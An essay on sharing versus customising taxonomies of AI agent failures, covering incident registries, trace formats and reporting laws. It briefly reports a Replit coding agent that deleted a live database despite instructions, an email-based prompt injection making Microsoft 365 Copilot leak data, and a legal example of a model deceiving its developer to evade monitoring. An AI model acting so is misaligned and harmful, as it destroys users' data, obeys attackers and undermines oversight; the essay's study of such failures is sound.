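To compare the final designs, the team applied one frozen taxonomy to all of them. The taxonomy, which came from the AdaMAST search, had a code for wrong final answers by a "checker" agent. That code appeared eight times in the AdaMAST design and never in the others, but the MAST-guided design had no checker, so the code could not apply to it. Even a team that favours custom taxonomies needed a common one for comparison, and the choice of taxonomy affected what they could find.

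### The case for sharing

Psychiatry shows what can happen without shared definitions. In the 1960s, psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia much more often than psychiatrists in London. When researchers assessed patients in both cities by the same criteria, most of the difference disappeared, which suggested that it came largely from how the psychiatrists made their diagnoses. Differences between published failure rates for agents could likewise come from how researchers classify failures, and common definitions would help them find out. Shah and colleagues recommend using their own fault categories to label datasets and compare agent frameworks consistently.

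Shared categories would also make it easier to pool data on rare failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysing incidents across a whole population requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

The third benefit is less duplicated work. *Diagnosing with Insights* draws on MAST and other earlier categories but still arranges its ten failure modes into new groups for reasoning, control flow and action. Automation could make this duplication much worse, because an AdaMAST draft typically takes 17 calls to a language model, plus repairs and the agreement test. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues have already analysed 203 generated taxonomies, which contain 4,498 codes in total. Many of these codes presumably overlap, but someone would have to identify which ones.

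### The case against fixing the categories now

Agents are changing quickly, so a taxonomy can become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on the AI methods used before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the categories continually would solve that problem but make it hard to compare failures over time.

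Most of the existing categories are also barely tested. No outside team has published a replication of MAST's agreement scores using its original definitions, and there is even less evidence that any category identifies a real cause. Researchers adopting a standard today would have to choose between taxonomies without knowing which of them work.

One list may not suit every purpose, either. Wang and colleagues point out that errors, harms, risks and failures to function are not interchangeable. An agent can harm someone while working exactly as built, or crash without harming anyone.

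A checklist can also lead coders to find what is on it. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues asked language models to predict whether a run had succeeded, with a failure taxonomy in the prompt. When the models had to check the run against each code before answering, their accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. The models found real flaws in the reasoning of successful runs and wrongly concluded that the runs had failed. The effect may be weaker in people, but nobody has run the same test on human coders of agent failures.

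#### When a category comes to seem real

The best-documented dispute over standard categories concerns psychiatry's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The third edition, published in 1980, replaced loose descriptions with explicit lists of symptoms so that clinicians would agree on diagnoses more often. Researchers, insurers and drug regulators then organised much of their work around its categories.

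In 2010 Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued that people had come to treat the provisional categories of the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, as real entities. Researchers usually recruited patients by DSM diagnosis, so they were unlikely to discover that one diagnosis covered several disorders, or that two diagnoses were the same disorder. In 2013 a later director, Thomas Insel, wrote that the manual's strength was reliability and its weakness was validity, and that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. Even its reliability was uneven, since in trials for the fifth edition, pairs of clinicians who separately interviewed the same patients reached a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression.

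Unlike psychiatrists, agent researchers can change the step they suspect caused a failure, rerun the agent and see whether the outcome changes. They can test a category this way only if they keep the traces as well as the labels.

#### Categories as infrastructure

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star explain in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) how classifications become infrastructure. Once forms, databases and budgets depend on a set of categories, people stop noticing the categories and find them hard to change. Things without a category tend to drop out of the records. Jabin describes a similar feedback loop in patient safety, in which hospitals keep recognising and addressing the kinds of incident their categories describe well, while other kinds go unnoticed.

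The ToMAS benchmark is built from MAST's labels, so a change to MAST's categories would also affect which agents appear good at understanding their partners.

Waiting also has drawbacks, as WHO found when its framework arrived after many reporting systems already existed. If AI companies spend several years building monitoring tools around their own categories, they may have little reason to switch to a better taxonomy later. It therefore makes sense to standardise early what researchers can agree on without settling what causes agents to fail.

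### Sharing less than a full taxonomy

Several designs fall between one taxonomy for everyone and a new one for each study. Each removes some sources of disagreement and leaves others.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A small common core, with local categories | Different definitions of the failures that occur almost everywhere | Differences between local categories, and in what each study counts |
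| Separate fields for symptom, cause and consequence | Confusion between what happened, why it happened and who was harmed | Disputes about the cause and who was responsible |
| Published mappings | Guesswork about which categories are meant to correspond | Failures that fit one category but not its supposed match |
| Version numbers and expiry dates | Doubt about which definitions the coders used | The problem of converting older counts |
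| A common trace format | Differences in how systems record the same events | Disputes about which event was a failure, and what to call it |

#### A common core

A shared core could start with failures that appear in many taxonomies, such as loops, badly formatted output and running out of context. Researchers could add local categories for other failures, as long as they reported the core ones separately. But a failure can be widespread and still hard to code, as repetition was in *Repair or Resample?*. A useful core would need a rule for when a reasonable retry becomes a loop, and outside coders would have to test that rule. Studies would also have to report the same unit, such as the share of attempted runs in which each failure occurs.

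#### Separate fields

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how separate fields work in practice. The registry contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events, mostly involving agents built on generative AI. Separate fields describe who or what acted, how the event became public, how it happened and whether anyone was harmed. The registry marks a field as missing if the sources don't establish the fact.

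Two records show why the outcome needs its own field. A coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Both are loosely "incidents", but only the first belongs in a count of actual harm. Across the registry, 87 of the 92 safety failures without an attacker caused harm, compared with 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors disclosed.

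Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records would raise that share to 40%. These shares depend on which records the registry collected, so they don't measure how dangerous agents are. Kumar and colleagues explicitly warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

Even with separate fields, it can still be unclear who was responsible. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had really acted. The share of agent actions that caused harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how these cases are resolved. A second person reviewed every record but could see the original labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement.

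Separate fields let researchers leave out a doubtful judgment and still use the rest of a record. Li and colleagues don't compare responsibility for failures in research papers with responsibility for those on GitHub, because people had not fully checked the language model's labels for the papers. They could still compare the stages at which the failures occurred.

#### Mappings that show their gaps

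The registry also maps its records to the ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It assigns at least one risk to 451 records and marks the other 36 as out of scope. Readers can therefore tell a record that doesn't fit OWASP's list from one that nobody has mapped yet, which many published mappings don't allow.

Comparing coverage is safer than converting counts because it doesn't require knowing how often failures occur. Kumar and colleagues sorted the 1,054 test cases of InjecAgent, a security benchmark, into the registry's categories. The tests covered only three of the registry's 12 "attack surfaces", the parts of a system where a failure can begin, and every test involved an attacker. Developers who relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for failures like the 92 in the registry that involved no attacker.

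A mapping between taxonomies can't fix unclear categories. Madvil and colleagues used a language model to translate their tool's findings into TRAIL's categories. They report that TRAIL's overlapping definitions made the translation difficult, just as they had made annotation difficult for people.

#### Versions and expiry dates

Version numbers would have prevented some of the confusion over MAST's percentages, which later papers quote from different drafts. Giving each failure an identifier separate from its category also helps. Each record in the Agent Incident Registry has a permanent number, so researchers can relabel old cases without losing track of them. Software security makes the same separation, with one numbering system for individual vulnerabilities (CVE) and another for types of weakness (CWE).

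A taxonomy could also have an expiry date, after which its maintainers would have to test it on traces from current agents. This would make it harder for a provisional category to become permanent by default. Counts from before and after each revision still wouldn't be directly comparable, so researchers would need to code some of the same runs under both versions. Health statisticians already do this with a set of death certificates when the International Classification of Diseases changes.

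### A common format for traces

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, is developing common names for what agents do. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, along with fields such as the model and token count. AI companies have begun to support the format. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a way to export OpenTelemetry traces from its Claude Platform in October 2026.

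Following the conventions would only partly help in the calendar example from the first section. Two companies that did so would record the agent's calls to the calendar in the same way. The rejected date would probably have an error type because that call failed, but the misread time zone would have none because every call succeeded. The error types themselves are not standardised either, since developers can enter their own values and the only predefined one is a fallback for "other".

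TRAIL's traces already use a common format, OpenTelemetry, but its annotators still placed the same malformed call sometimes in the model's step and sometimes in the tool's. A common format also would not settle whether coders should label every error or, like Barke and colleagues, only the critical one.

The conventions also make some of the most useful evidence optional, including the agent's instructions and the messages it received. A research standard would have to require this evidence, because similar gaps made some failures in Who&When hard to locate. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

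OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), one update renamed the field that identifies the AI provider, and as of May 2026 a stable version had no public timeline. Boyu Wang reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry advises developers of existing tools not to switch to the newer names by default, so researchers who pool traces will have to handle both the old and new names.

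Connecting each new agent framework to the conventions also takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results.

### Incident reports and the law

Governments have started to set their own definitions because a reporting law has to specify what companies must report. Sidhu and colleagues argue that these definitions must eventually be reconciled because they determine legal duties, but that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they answer different questions.

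Legal definitions of a reportable AI incident currently differ on whether harm must have occurred. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" that led to harms such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law SB 53 also covers some events that have harmed nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition. The same deception could therefore appear in California's records but not among the EU's serious incidents, so comparing the totals directly would be misleading.

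Reporting forms also differ in how they record causes. The European Commission's draft form begins with open questions about what went wrong and leaves definitive causes to a later report. The OECD's framework offers categories from the start, such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse. Categories are easier to count than open answers, but reporters have to choose one when they may know least about the cause.

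*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that the EU extend mandatory reporting to all types of AI incident and classify them under a common taxonomy. Its suggested taxonomy combines one scheme for risks with another for harms, so it is closer to a form with separate fields than to a single list.

Some groups are also making these schemes machine-readable. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) finds that AVID, a machine-readable taxonomy, is easier to extend and to connect to other data than the other incident taxonomies it reviews. Such formats let databases exchange labels reliably, but two coders can still choose different labels for the same event.

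The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A researcher who wants to count all the incidents under one taxonomy would still have to classify many of them.
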